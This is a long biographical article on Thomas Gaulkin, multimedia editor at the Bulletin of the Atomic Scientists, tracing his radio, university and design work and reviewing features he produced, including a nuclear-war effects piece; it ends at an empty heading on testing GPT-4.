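# Thomas Gaulkin: career and work at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

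## Radio and university work before the Bulletin, 1999 to 2018

Thomas Gaulkin is the multimedia editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago nonprofit publisher that covers man-made threats to human survival. Before joining it in 2018, he worked on a daily radio program about world affairs and then spent about ten years in communications at the University of Chicago. The order of those jobs comes almost entirely from the one-paragraph staff biography on the Bulletin's *Thomas Gaulkin* page. A Chicago radio station and the university's news site back up parts of it.

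Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It first covered nuclear danger and now also covers climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, a category that includes biological threats and artificial intelligence. Its free website has more than 500,000 readers a month, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and its subscription magazine comes out every two months. The magazine was published only in digital form between 2008 and December 2025, a period that includes Gaulkin's first seven years there. The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which represents how close humanity is to catastrophe as the time left until midnight. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, not its editors, sets the Clock each year. In January 2026 the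 board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

### Worldview

Gaulkin's documented career starts in 1999 at Worldview, the global affairs program of Chicago Public Radio (WBEZ). The show began in 1994 and ran for 25 years with one host, Jerome McDonnell, according to *Julian Hayda*, WBEZ's page of items by one of the show's last producers. It aired at noon for about 50 minutes. WBEZ's podcast listing describes conversations about international issues "and their local impact", along with reviews of foreign films and commentaries on human rights. The last noontime broadcast was on October 4, 2019.

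Most episodes of Worldview had two or three separate conversations. On the morning of September 10, 2019, President Trump announced that he had fired John Bolton, his national security adviser. On that day's episode, Uri Friedman, a staff writer at The Atlantic, discussed the firing and Trump's cancellation of peace talks with the Taliban. The show followed this with a conversation with Gaulkin, as a former producer, and a segment on a group in Haiti that offers alternatives to charcoal. By then the show also had regular segments on food on Mondays, music on Wednesdays and Chicago cultural events on Fridays. The format may have been different when Gaulkin worked there.

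Producers on a daily program like this generally do most of the off-air work, which includes picking subjects, finding knowledgeable guests who are free at noon, reading enough to brief the host, drafting introductions and questions, editing tape and keeping each segment to its time. Morning news can force them to change the day's plan. No published account describes which of these jobs Gaulkin did or identifies particular episodes as Gaulkin's.

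During its anniversary year, the station replayed a 1999 interview with the historian Jonathan Spence about protest in China, a 2002 conversation about how Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy, and the show from September 12, 2001, the day after the attacks. The September 12 show aired during Gaulkin's first stint at the station, which ran from 1999 to 2002. The other two date from the first and last calendar years of that stint, and he may or may not have been there for them, since neither the Bulletin nor the station gives months. The station doesn't credit him with any of the three in its notes on the replays.

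Gaulkin returned to Worldview in 2006. His activities during the four years he was away are not documented. Dave McGuire produced the show from 2003 to 2006.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists writes that Gaulkin "produced" Worldview in those years, while Steve Bynum (2019), in *#WV25*, the station's notice of the anniversary conversation, writes that he "co-produced" it. Both give the same dates, and the difference is probably one of phrasing. "Produced" needn't mean that anyone ran the show alone, since Worldview had at least two producers at once in its final weeks, Bynum and Julian Hayda, and the station's own notes use "produced" for McGuire. Still, Bynum was writing for the station that made the program, and "co-produced" is the more careful claim. It seems safest to call Gaulkin one of the show's producers.

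The September 10 conversation was part of a series for Worldview's 25th year, in which the program invited back former producers, including Gretchen Helfrich, the first producer, and Joe Linstroth, by then at Michigan Public Radio. Gaulkin appeared less than a month before the program ended. Bynum's notice said Gaulkin would reminisce with McDonnell about favorite moments on the show and talk about how working on it and "growing up in a diplomatic family" had affected the way he saw the world. The notice is the only place where anyone connects Gaulkin's upbringing with his outlook, but it describes what the two men were going to discuss and does not include his answers.

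Bynum also called the Bulletin a "longtime Worldview partner and co-collaborator", but the notice doesn't establish that Gaulkin got to know the Bulletin through the radio program before he went to work there. Bynum didn't say when the partnership began or what it involved, and by 2019 Gaulkin had already been at the Bulletin for a year or so. The two organizations may have started working together long after he left the station.

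### The University of Chicago

According to the Bulletin's biography, Gaulkin spent "the previous decade" before 2018 at the university. That puts his start there at around 2008 and leaves another gap in the record after his second stint in radio. He worked first for two research centers, the Center for International Studies and the Center for International Social Science Research, and later became Director of News and Online Content for the Division of the Social Sciences. The biography is the only source for these posts and doesn't give dates for each one.

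The Center for International Studies at the University of Chicago ran a series of public talks with several partners, including a bookshop and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and released recordings as a podcast, *The World Beyond the Headlines*. According to the podcast's notes, the series aims to bring scholars and journalists together to discuss major international issues "and how they are covered in the media". In 2010, during Gaulkin's decade at the university, the speakers included the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the financial crisis and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then secretary general of NATO, on Afghanistan. There was also a two-hour panel on whether Asian carp would invade the Great Lakes. Many of these subjects were similar to those covered on Worldview. But Gaulkin is not credited in the entries for these talks, and whether he contributed to the series is unknown.

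The other center, the University of Chicago's *Center for International Social Science Research*, is more of a research body. The university's catalog describes it as a community of scholars who do empirical international research across the social sciences. A communications job there would presumably have involved explaining that research to people outside the center, though no description of Gaulkin's duties at either center has turned up.

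The University of Chicago news site's author page, *Thomas Gaulkin*, lists three articles from his last post before the Bulletin, dated July 2017 to January 2018. All three are news stories that explain a faculty member's published work with that scholar's help, and they cover very different subjects.

The earliest, *Bird songs provide insight into how developing brain forms memories*, is about an experiment on zebra finches by Sarah London, a psychologist, and Somayeh Ahmadiantehrani, a postdoctoral fellow. Young male finches learn one song from an adult during a fixed period of their development and then sing their own version of it for life. The researchers studied mTOR, a chain of molecular signals inside cells that other scientists had linked to autism. They confirmed that these signals were present in the young birds' brains and that hearing a song switched them on in the region that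 processes sound. Then they used drugs to temporarily lower the signaling in some birds and raise it in others. Either change made the birds worse at copying their tutor. They could still imitate parts of the adult's song, but their own songs were shorter and simpler. Birds with raised mTOR activity also engaged less with the adult, which the article compares with behavior seen in autistic children. Gaulkin included London's caution that the lab was "not investigating autism per se".

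*Scholars take aim at false positives in research*, published in September 2017, covered a commentary in Nature Human Behaviour by 72 scholars, including the Chicago economist John List. Since the 1920s, researchers have tended to call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The scholars proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 for new findings and calling results that met only the old one "suggestive". Their reason, according to the article, was that only 24 percent of psychology studies and 44 percent of economics studies that had met the old standard held up when other researchers repeated them. The scholars calculated that the stricter threshold would roughly double those rates. They also said that many of them would prefer to summarize data in some way other than p-values.

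The story makes a common mistake when it explains a p-value below 0.05 as a less than 5 percent probability that a study's conclusions are due to chance. A p-value is how often data at least this striking would turn up if there were no real effect, which can be a very different number. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas and only 100 are true. At the 0.05 threshold, about 45 of the 900 false ideas will pass by chance. If the studies also detect 80 of the true ones, then 45 of the 125 "discoveries", more than a third, are wrong. At 0.005, only four or five false ideas pass. The gap between 5 percent and a third is much of what worried the 72 scholars, and unfortunately the story's definition hides it. The science news site Phys.org republished the story three days later under Gaulkin's byline as *Scholars take aim at false positives in research* (Gaulkin, 2017).

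The third article, *Sociologist's research on Filipino leader reveals insights into populist politics*, is closest to the international politics of Gaulkin's radio years. Joseph Estrada, a film actor who became president of the Philippines, lost office in 2001 and was later convicted of plundering $80 million from the government. Manila's poor stayed loyal to him anyway, and he ran again in 2010 after a pardon. Marco Garrido, a sociologist at the university, traveled with that campaign and talked with poor residents around the city to find out why they still supported Estrada.

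Garrido argued that poor people supported Estrada because they thought he was sincere. Other candidates also courted them, but those efforts looked inconsistent and put on. Estrada's speeches were nothing special, but people remembered how he behaved with them. Two supporters described their awe at watching him eat with his fingers, as they did. Garrido found that these stories mattered even more once people told them to each other. Neighbors who already liked Estrada confirmed one another's accounts until the whole community took a private opinion as fact. Garrido disputed earlier research, which had tended to portray the poor as easy for skilled politicians to manipulate. The article ends with the United States, where Donald Trump had been president for a year. Garrido said that American audiences had become interested in the Estrada case because they could now see a connection that had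 always been there.

According to a note at the foot of the Garrido article, it first ran on the website of the Division of the Social Sciences, where Gaulkin was in charge of news. So the three articles are probably only part of what he wrote in that job, and they don't show what else it involved. "Online content" could cover anything from editing web pages to making videos. No design or video credits from his university years have come to light.

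The Garrido story is dated January 29, 2018, and Gaulkin moved to the Bulletin sometime that year. There is no public account of who approached whom or what the Bulletin was looking for. By September 2019 he was its multimedia editor, a job that involved a good deal of visual design. Neither the Bulletin's biography nor the station's notice includes anything about his education or any training in design.

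## Videos, explainers and election features, 2018 to 2021

Gaulkin probably started at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the first few months of 2018. Its *Multimedia* page, which seems to run from newest to oldest, lists two of his pieces, "A primer on resilience" and "Doomsday Slam", below an interview with former secretary of state Madeleine Albright. The interview's picture file is dated April 23, 2018. The page has no descriptions, and the two titles don't make the pieces' content clear.

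His next subject, North Korea, is clearer. That spring President Trump and Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, were preparing for their first summit. Trump called it off in a letter on May 24, then went ahead with it in June. Five items in a row on the page deal with North Korea and the summit, and two of them are Gaulkin's. One is "How the Bulletin anticipated Trump's letter to Kim", presumably about the May 24 letter. The other is "North Korea is not crazy". Its title puts him on one side of a long argument over whether the North Korean government is irrational or makes calculated choices to survive. Much of nuclear policy depends on the answer, because deterrence only works on leaders who weigh the consequences of an attack.

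"What the world said about climate change" appears further up the page, with a picture of the United Nations General Assembly, which suggests a compilation of speeches. Three recordings from the Bulletin's 2018 annual dinner follow. Jerry Brown, then governor of California, and Yangyang Cheng, the winner of that year's Rieser Award, both spoke. The keynote conversation included William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president. All three recordings have Gaulkin's byline, which presumably means that he filmed, edited or posted them.

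### Say WHAT?

In 2018 the Bulletin also introduced a video series, Say WHAT?, which its *Annual Report 2019* described as taking "clear-eyed looks at fuzzy policy". Usually, an expert was asked what was wrong with something strange that a government or company had said or done. In *Our best video and audio*, his review of the year's multimedia, Gaulkin (2019) mentioned episodes on how pleased the US secretary of state was that Arctic ice was melting, on new American warheads that are more likely to be used, and on Facebook's treatment of truth as optional. He didn't say who made each episode, but his name is on two of the 2019 installments in the annual report.

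He made "North Korean ballistic missile tests are very standard. Say WHAT?" with John Krzyzaniak, an associate editor. North Korea had fired at least 18 missiles since May 2019, according to the Stimson Center's *North Korea Missile Tests, ‘Very Standard’ to Trump*. Trump kept dismissing them as short-range and "very standard", the phrase borrowed for the episode's title, though he conceded that there might be a United Nations violation. Iran was also testing ballistic missiles then, and the White House condemned those tests every time. The episode is about why the same kind of test got such different responses.

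The expert was Alexandra Bell, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation who became the Bulletin's president in 2025. She argued that this inconsistency had dangerous consequences. The Bulletin's summary doesn't list them, but the background it gives makes the problem fairly clear. Iran had no nuclear weapons and had accepted limits on its nuclear program in a 2015 agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018. North Korea had built and tested nuclear weapons, and Trump became the first sitting US president to meet its leader. Other governments could reasonably conclude that nuclear weapons earn more respect than agreements do. The contrast was odder still because the UN Security Council had banned all North Korean ballistic missile launches but had only called on Iran to refrain from work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.

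Gaulkin has the sole byline on the other episode, "Hey, let's fight global pandemics by maybe starting one… Say WHAT?" It is about whether scientists should prepare for pandemics through "gain of function" research, which alters viruses that might cause a pandemic so that they spread more easily among new species, including humans. The Bulletin's summary mentions two unnamed "elite researchers" who thought this was a great idea, but doesn't identify the expert in the video. The argument, which is more or less in the title, is that an accident with such a virus could start the outbreak the research is meant to prevent.

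That objection is serious, and many scientists share it. Supporters of the research reply that it can show which viruses in nature are closest to becoming dangerous to people, so health agencies know what to watch for. Gaulkin gave little space to this argument in his review. He said the episode was about government-funded labs "creating killer viruses on purpose", which is true only in the sense that the scientists altered the viruses deliberately, in order to study them. The review came out on December 23, 2019, about a week before the first international reports of what became Covid-19, so the episode wasn't a comment on where that virus came from.

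In the same review, Gaulkin said his favorite item of the year was a 20-second piece of raw footage from Trump's second summit with Kim, in Hanoi that February, which ended without a deal. The clip came from the pool camera, whose pictures news organizations share. Someone announces, barely audibly, that "there's been a program change", and then there is dead air. Gaulkin wrote that people usually discard such footage and that nothing else captured so well how Trump's approach to North Korea had gone wrong. The choice suits a radio producer, since almost everything of interest in the clip is in the sound.

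He also included his own short piece, "For whom the climate bell tolls, at two minutes to noon", about activists who ring bells to alert people to climate change. Most of the other highlights were colleagues' work, such as deputy editor Dan Drollette's multimedia report on an offshore wind farm and editor-in-chief John Mecklin's interview with the film director Werner Herzog.

### Bad uses for bombs, and a debate scorecard

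In August 2019 the news site Axios reported that Trump had suggested using nuclear weapons to stop hurricanes. Inverse, a science and culture site, noted that Trump called the story "FAKE NEWS". It also explained that the idea wouldn't work because a hurricane releases so much more energy than a nuclear weapon that the explosion would barely disturb it.

Other commentators had already made that point, so Gaulkin's "Things you shouldn't nuke" covered the many other bad ideas that the power of nuclear explosions has inspired over the years. From 1958 to 1975, the US government's Plowshare Program tested nuclear explosives for industrial purposes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. The government ended the program because of its cost, the environmental damage and doubts about its feasibility. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010,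 some people proposed closing the well with a nuclear weapon. The center's concern about the hurricane idea was political, because other countries couldn't be sure that an explosion was meant only to affect the weather, and they could use the same excuse to test their own weapons.

The Bulletin's scorecard for the Democratic presidential debates, by Mecklin and Gaulkin, came out in June 2019, ahead of the first debates in Miami. The Bulletin didn't score the candidates. The scorecard was a sheet for viewers to print out and mark whenever a candidate brought up one of the listed topics, as Spinazze (2019), who worked in the Bulletin's communications office, explained on the day of the first debate. The topics were:

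| Area | Topics to listen for |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | no first use, sole launch authority, low-yield weapons, North Korea's arsenal, the Iran agreement |
| Climate change | wind and solar power, nuclear energy, electric cars, a price on carbon (through a tax or cap-and-trade), the Green New Deal |
| Disruptive technologies | killer robots, deep fakes, artificial intelligence, Russian election interference, regulation of Facebook |

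"No first use" is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, and "sole launch authority" is the US president's power to order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

The Bulletin later wrote in its annual report that the scorecard would help voters assess which candidate was best placed to respond to these dangers. But the scorecard tallied topics, which can't really substitute for judging policies. A candidate who wanted to build more low-yield warheads would get the same mark as one who wanted to scrap them. The results also depended on the moderators, because if they never asked about nuclear weapons, that part of every candidate's sheet would be mostly blank. Spinazze more modestly said the sheet showed who did and didn't want to talk about the issues, which seems more accurate. She also presented the debates as a chance for moderators to add some substance.

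The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Existential Threat Scorecard* (2020), for the first debate between Trump and Joe Biden on September 29, 2020, added a column for the moderator, Chris Wallace of Fox News, beside those for the candidates. It also added a section on the pandemic and many more jokes, including a row for "super-duper missile" and bonus points for "Malarkey" and "Believe me", and now resembled a bingo card. The scorecard is unsigned, so Gaulkin's part in this version is uncertain. The format lasted at least until the summer of 2024, when Mecklin (2024), in *Is there any debate?*, offered readers another scorecard for Biden and Trump.

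### Audience and staff in 2019

The Bulletin's annual report for 2019 listed 2.8 million website visitors, up 22 percent from 2018. Half of the audience was outside the United States, and half was under 35. In a letter in the same report, Mecklin gave the figure as 2.83 million "visits". One person can visit many times, and it is unclear from the report whether the Bulletin counted visitors or visits. The site had 4.3 million pageviews that year.

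It is hard to judge Gaulkin's work from any of this, because Mecklin gave no figures for Say WHAT?, the nuking piece or the scorecard. He picked out several written articles as big draws, including a piece by young climate strikers with more than 80,000 pageviews and a fact-check of the candidate Andrew Yang's claims about thorium with more than 28,000.

The staff list at the end of the report has 16 names, including "Thomas Gaulkin, Multimedia Editor". Nobody else's title mentions multimedia or design, though Robert K. Elder was chief digital officer. With a staff that small, Gaulkin probably worked on many things that don't carry his name.

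### Poems from the front page

In 2020 Gaulkin began publishing *The A1 Verse* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a series of poems he made by cutting phrases out of front-page New York Times stories and arranging them as verse. The name refers to the front page's number, A1. According to the series' standing introduction, a Times story is occasionally so well written and so relevant to the Bulletin's concerns that snippets of it produce "something that approaches … poetry". At least 16 of the poems had appeared by the end of 2021, most of them about Covid-19 and a few about Iran, nuclear weapons and the denial of science. Some titles are literary jokes, such as "The cruelest months", after T. S. Eliot, and "Pandemic of words, words, words", after Hamlet.

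The best of the poems make a point through the order of their phrases. In a poem of December 7, 2020, Gaulkin (2020) kept little of a story about the first vaccine shipments except its expressions of time. They run from "by mid-January" through "by the end of the week" to "within hours", so the wait gets shorter with each line, and the poem ends with the remark that the hopeful comments continued. The headline is about vaccines that may ship in days while cases pass a record. Gaulkin added no words of his own, but the order plainly conveys skepticism about official optimism, and one of the keywords on the piece is "pandemic optimism".

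Others are closer to mood pieces. "Waxing pandemic" (Gaulkin, 2021), in *The A1 Verse*, draws on Campbell Robertson's report on struggling communities, in which people blame the full moon for wild behavior and it feels like a full moon every day. It ends with the thought that there are plenty of numbers but they "do not capture the feeling". Gaulkin's poem of December 21, 2021, drawn from two stories about the Omicron variant, ends in nearly the same words, with the news and the weather failing to "capture the world". The sentences are the reporters', so it would be a stretch to treat them as his considered opinion, though the theme is slightly surprising for someone whose job included charts and infographics. He also drew or assembled the illustration for the December poem, one of the few pictures from these years with his name on it.

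The Bulletin's tag pages also list under his name two podcast items and two infographics, one made with Krzyzaniak. The pages give no dates that would place these items in this period.

### Design for other writers' stories

Gaulkin's clearest design credit from these years, "Art direction by Thomas Gaulkin", is on a long investigation published on February 8, 2021. *Why is America getting a new $100 billion nuclear weapon?* (Eaves, 2021) is about the missile with which the US Air Force planned to replace the Minuteman III, its existing land-based nuclear missile. Art direction usually means choosing or commissioning images and deciding how they fit with the text. It doesn't imply that he made the images, and the opening photograph, of a test launch in California, is the Air Force's own.

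The new missile, since named Sentinel, would be as long as a bowling lane and carry a warhead more than 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force planned to order more than 600 of them. For the story, Eaves visited missile fields in Montana, a rocket-testing range in Utah and an underground launch control center, and went through the lobbying records of big weapons makers. She concluded that the reasons for building the missile had surprisingly little to do with national defense. Voters disliked it, and many military leaders doubted its strategic value.

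In October 2021 Gaulkin worked on *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. It was published the day before the 60th anniversary of the test. Soviet scientists designed the bomb for 100 megatons, the equivalent of 100 million tons of TNT, and tested it at half that. American officials publicly dismissed it as a political stunt. Wellerstein, a historian, used declassified files to show that they secretly and seriously considered building bombs of 50 to 100 megatons themselves, and kept equipment ready to test them even after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

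Some of the pictures support that argument. Photographs show two enormous American bomb casings from the 1960s, one about as large as a B-52 could hold and the other so big that it hung partly outside the plane. Another image shows a heavily redacted page from a 1954 meeting at which the physicist Edward Teller proposed bombs far larger than these. The feature also includes stills from a once-secret Soviet film of the test, which Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, released in 2020.

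The feature compares six weapons, from Hiroshima's 15 kilotons to the Tsar Bomba's 50 megatons, a ratio of more than 3,300 to one. Any designer would find that range hard to show to scale. If Hiroshima's bar in a chart were one millimeter long, the Tsar Bomba's would be over three meters. Squares with areas proportional to yield would fit on a screen, with the smallest one millimeter wide and the largest about 58, but most people underestimate differences in area.

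On his own blog, in *The possibility of bigger bangs*, Wellerstein (2021) wrote that he had wanted the article to be "a visual feast" and was very pleased with the result. He thanked Gaulkin for "the nearly all-nighter I suspect he put in on this" but didn't list what Gaulkin had done. Wellerstein also worked on images for the article. One of them, a set of mushroom clouds rendered in Google Earth, didn't make it in. He wrote that it didn't really fit and that he found the colors jarring.

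## Maps, data graphics and the nuclear war feature of 2022

In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put new emphasis on telling stories with maps and data graphics. Gaulkin described the change in *Mapped, photographed, charted* (Gaulkin, 2022), his December 29 review of the year's visual work. He credited several colleagues by name, which makes the review the best record of who did what that year.

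By then Gaulkin had help from Erik English, a new associate multimedia editor. English worked with biosecurity experts to relaunch Global Biolabs, which Gaulkin called the year's most substantial map effort. The map shows where the world's most secure biological laboratories are and what they do. The Bulletin's partner, an initiative called GlobalBiolabs, also gathers details of the labs' safety policies, according to a December newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Gaulkin wrote that these labs could stop another pandemic or start one. This description is fairer to the scientists than his 2019 remark about labs making killer viruses on purpose.

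English also designed the layout for Paul Tullis's investigation of the threat of an avian flu outbreak starting in the Netherlands, which combined photographs, moving graphics and a map. Gaulkin took it as proof that "magazine-quality storytelling" had become a permanent part of the Bulletin. Jessica McKenzie, the climate editor, put together "Silent Killer", a summer series on surviving extreme heat. English and Gaulkin share credit for one of its illustrations, and English made at least one of the graphics alone.

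Other maps from that year covered Russia's radioactive wrecks, the surprisingly long lives of American coal plants, and the food crisis in the Horn of Africa. Gaulkin wrote that "we" mapped these, so it is unclear whether he drew any of them himself.

### Footage from Ukraine

On February 23, 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bulletin published an installment of the Nuclear Notebook, its long-running series of estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. It put Russia's stockpile at about 4,477 weapons.

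Within hours of the invasion, the Bulletin was collecting video of it from social media, and it made compilations on February 24 and 27. Gaulkin described tanks and helicopters coming in, missiles hitting apartment buildings and nuclear plants, and frightened people in underground shelters. The mention of nuclear plants is a little puzzling because, although Russian troops seized the closed Chernobyl plant on the first day, the best-known attack on a working plant, at Zaporizhzhia, came on March 4, after both compilations.

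Gaulkin didn't say in his review who found and edited the clips or how the staff checked them. As multimedia editor, he was probably involved in finding and editing them. Video on social media can easily be old or from somewhere else, unlike the pool footage from Hanoi that he had praised in 2019. He thought some of the Ukrainian footage might be evidence of war crimes, which would make the origin of each clip important.

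### Nowhere to hide

The year's biggest success was *Nowhere to hide*, a long feature about what a nuclear war would do, published on October 20. President Putin had made repeated nuclear threats, and the 60th anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis had just arrived. Mecklin and his team wanted to bring new research by the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues to a broad audience, according to the newsletter *90 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). François Diaz-Maurin, an associate editor, wrote the text, and the credit line adds "Design by Thomas Gaulkin". The German magazine Das Blättchen later reprinted the text without its graphics as *Nirgendwo kann man sich verstecken* (Diaz-Maurin, 2022), and comparing the two versions makes it easier to see what the design contributed.

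The feature opens with a New York City public service video in which a woman casually announces a nuclear attack and tells people to get inside and stay there. Diaz-Maurin points out that anyone close enough to the explosion will have no house to go into. He then describes, in order, the effects of a single 300-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Direct radiation lasts less than a second. A fireball more than 600 meters wide gives off enough heat to cause first-degree burns 13 kilometers away. The blast wave can destroy most houses within 4.7 kilometers, and radioactive fallout drifts downwind for days. In a city like New York, one such bomb would kill more than a million people within 24 hours and seriously injure about twice as many.

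Two of the distances seem to conflict. Diaz-Maurin writes that direct radiation can be lethal more than a mile away, but later says that people would have to be within 460 meters to receive 500 rem, a dose that is usually fatal without treatment. He doesn't explain the difference, but both could be right if the mile is a straight line from a bomb exploding high in the air and the 460 meters is measured along the ground.

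The second part moves from one bomb to two possible wars, a regional war between India and Pakistan and an all-out war between the United States and Russia. The third part describes how smoke from burning cities then causes a "nuclear winter". Soot rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain can't quickly wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher. The soot blocks light from reaching the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and growing seasons get shorter. It also heats the stratosphere, which destroys ozone and lets in more ultraviolet light. Fishing and livestock can't make up for the lost crops, and sea ice could close some of the ports that might have received food from abroad.

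The table compares the two wars. The figures are Diaz-Maurin's, except for famine deaths in the regional war, which come from *Nuclear Famine*, a 2022 report by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW).

| | India and Pakistan | United States and Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons used | 100 of 15 kilotons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | 360 million |
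| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million metric tons | 150 million metric tons |
| Drop in average global temperature | 1°C | 8°C |
| Loss of ozone worldwide | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Deaths from famine after two years | about 260 million | 5.34 billion |

Diaz-Maurin writes that famine could kill more than ten times as many people as the explosions, whether the war is small or large. The ratio is about 15 for the large war but slightly under ten for the small one.

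The "US–Russian" war also involves more countries than its name suggests. In the scenario, which comes from the 2008 Physics Today paper *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Russia aims 1,000 weapons at the United States and 200 each at France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The United States aims 1,100 each at Russia and China. Diaz-Maurin says that the two countries would fire at others as well, but he doesn't give this breakdown, and he compares the 360 million dead with the population of the United States. A reader could easily think that nearly all of the dead would be American or Russian.

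A footnote notes that the number of weapons is also out of date. A 2002 treaty allowed each side 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and a later one lowered the limit to 1,550. Diaz-Maurin argues that about 3,000 of today's warheads would have similar effects because they are, on average, much more powerful than 100 kilotons.

The famine figures come from a study published in *Nature Food* two months before the feature. The researchers modeled how soot from six wars would affect the climate and, in turn, crops and fisheries, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. The University of Colorado Boulder, where some of the researchers worked, led its announcement, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (CU Boulder, 2022), with the estimate of more than 5 billion deaths.

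Part of the nuclear winter theory has been tested in the real world. Smoke from huge wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 warmed in the sun and rose much as the theory predicts, and the researchers' models reproduced this accurately. But the Australian fires put only about 0.02 million metric tons of soot into the air, and even the regional war would involve 250 times as much. Those fires also burned wood, so they don't show how much soot a burning city would produce. Diaz-Maurin writes that nuclear winter was controversial at first and that better climate models now support it. But the amount of soot is an input to those models. Researchers can use them to estimate what 5 million tons would do to the harvest in India, but not whether 100 bombs would send up that much, and I expect most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

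In May 2026 the editors returned to the subject in *Nuclear winter* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), asking experts about limited wars that might stay below the threshold for an irreversible nuclear winter. They asked whether such scenarios exist, given the risk of escalation, and whether studying them makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

### What the design added, and how readers responded

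The Bulletin also published a Chinese edition, *无处藏身* (迪亚兹-莫林, 2022), which keeps some of Gaulkin's layout. The death tolls appear on their own lines as the story advances: 1 million, 27 million, 360 million and finally 5.341 billion. Using plain numbers avoids the scale problem that the Tsar Bomba feature had, because no chart has to fit both 1 million and a figure more than 5,000 times as large. A graphic near the end shows how many people, and what share of the population, could starve after a regional or global war.

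The last of those numbers, the most important in the feature, appears in the graphics but not in Diaz-Maurin's running text. The German reprint leaves out the graphics, and its ending mentions only hundreds of millions or even billions of people starving.

The sequence can mislead a little. The first million deaths come from one 300-kiloton bomb on New York, while the 27 million come from 100 bombs, each a twentieth of that size, so one figure can't be multiplied to get the next. The 5.3 billion deaths would be about two-thirds of the people alive in 2022, not quite the "almost everyone else" of the title. In his review, Gaulkin went further and wrote that any nuclear attack could bring about "permanent global destruction". The feature supports that claim only if the attack leads to a much larger war.

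Gaulkin also wrote that he and Diaz-Maurin "drew on decades of research" for the piece, which suggests he did more than arrange a finished text. Neither has published an account of how they divided the work.

According to Gaulkin, the story had half a million views within days. He is the only source for the figure, but if it is right, it was unusually high for the Bulletin. The climate strikers' piece, one of its most popular of 2019, had a little over 80,000. Gaulkin hoped a few of the views came from the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states.

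The Bulletin also published the feature in Chinese. China is one of those states, and 1,100 warheads hit it in the larger scenario. Wang Na translated the text, and Zhao Tong, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed the translation. The Chinese edition has its own page on the Bulletin's website, which also credits Gaulkin with the design but gives only the original's publication date. The Bulletin highlighted the feature in its 2022 annual report. No award for it has been found.

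### Dixie Valley

Gaulkin's favorite piece to work on that year was *Showdown in Dixie Valley* (McKenzie, 2022), about the Dixie Valley toad, which is at most two inches long and lives only in 760 acres of Nevada wetland fed by hot springs. The company Ormat planned to build geothermal power plants there, which pump hot water out of the ground, use its heat to make electricity and return the cooler water. A conservation group and the Fallon Paiute-Shoshone Tribe sued the federal agency that had approved the project because they feared the project would change the springs or dry them up.

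Ormat's consultant had pumped an average of 1,600 gallons a minute from a test well and found "no apparent influence on the springs". A hydrologist working for the conservation group replied that the finished project would pump up to 14,000. McKenzie also visited nearby Jersey Valley, where a hot spring that had flowed for more than a century dried up within a few years after another Ormat plant opened. The company said no data had definitively shown it was responsible. McKenzie concluded that the toad was a small problem for geothermal energy compared with the cost of exploration, the technology and slow permits. Work at Dixie Meadows had stopped again by the time her story came out on November 7.

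Gaulkin is credited with the feature's maps. One shows the Great Basin Desert, which covers about 190,000 square miles, and an enlarged map marks four of Ormat's existing or proposed projects in Nevada. McKenzie took most of the photographs. The drone footage of the construction site came from Patrick Donnelly of the conservation group, who was involved in the dispute. The page also has a diagram of a geothermal plant, which has no separate credit.

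Gaulkin liked the way McKenzie's reporting "weaves through a feast of vivid photography, diagrams, and charts". One striking pair of pictures shows the same fissures at Steamboat Springs, near Reno, in 1868 and 2022. The pictures can't show why the place changed, but McKenzie explains in the text that an earthquake in 1900 wiped out the geyser and many of the springs, and that much of the remaining surface activity stopped after the power plants came in the 1980s. Her photograph from Jersey Valley shows a sign warning of hot water, next to a basin that no longer has any.

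## AI reporting, magazine covers and current role, late 2022 to 2026

Gaulkin's December 2022 review is mostly about maps and data graphics, but it ends with artificial intelligence programs that turn written descriptions into pictures, which had spread quickly that year. He wrote that these programs had brought an "ambivalent mix of pleasure and despair" to many people who, like him, work with images for a living. He didn't explain either feeling.

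The Bulletin had already used one of these programs, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, to produce the lead pictures for a package called "Will AI destroy art? Or just change it?" Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, had asked experts about the ethical, economic and artistic side of machine-made art for the package. Gaulkin left the quality of such pictures to "the eye of the beholder" but wrote that people need to agree fairly soon about the much bigger subject of the threat AI poses to society. He ended by joking that, "at least for now", the magazine's covers "are still generated by a human: me."

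Gaulkin bases some of his pictures on other people's. His illustration for a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) newsletter after that year's presidential election is credited jointly to him and two contributors to a stock image site. For his March 2023 article on GPT-4, he modified a picture by Tim West from the AI company DeepMind. Reworking existing images to fit a story takes skill, but it's probably also the kind of work that image generators can most easily replace.

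### Testing GPT-4 for weapons risks

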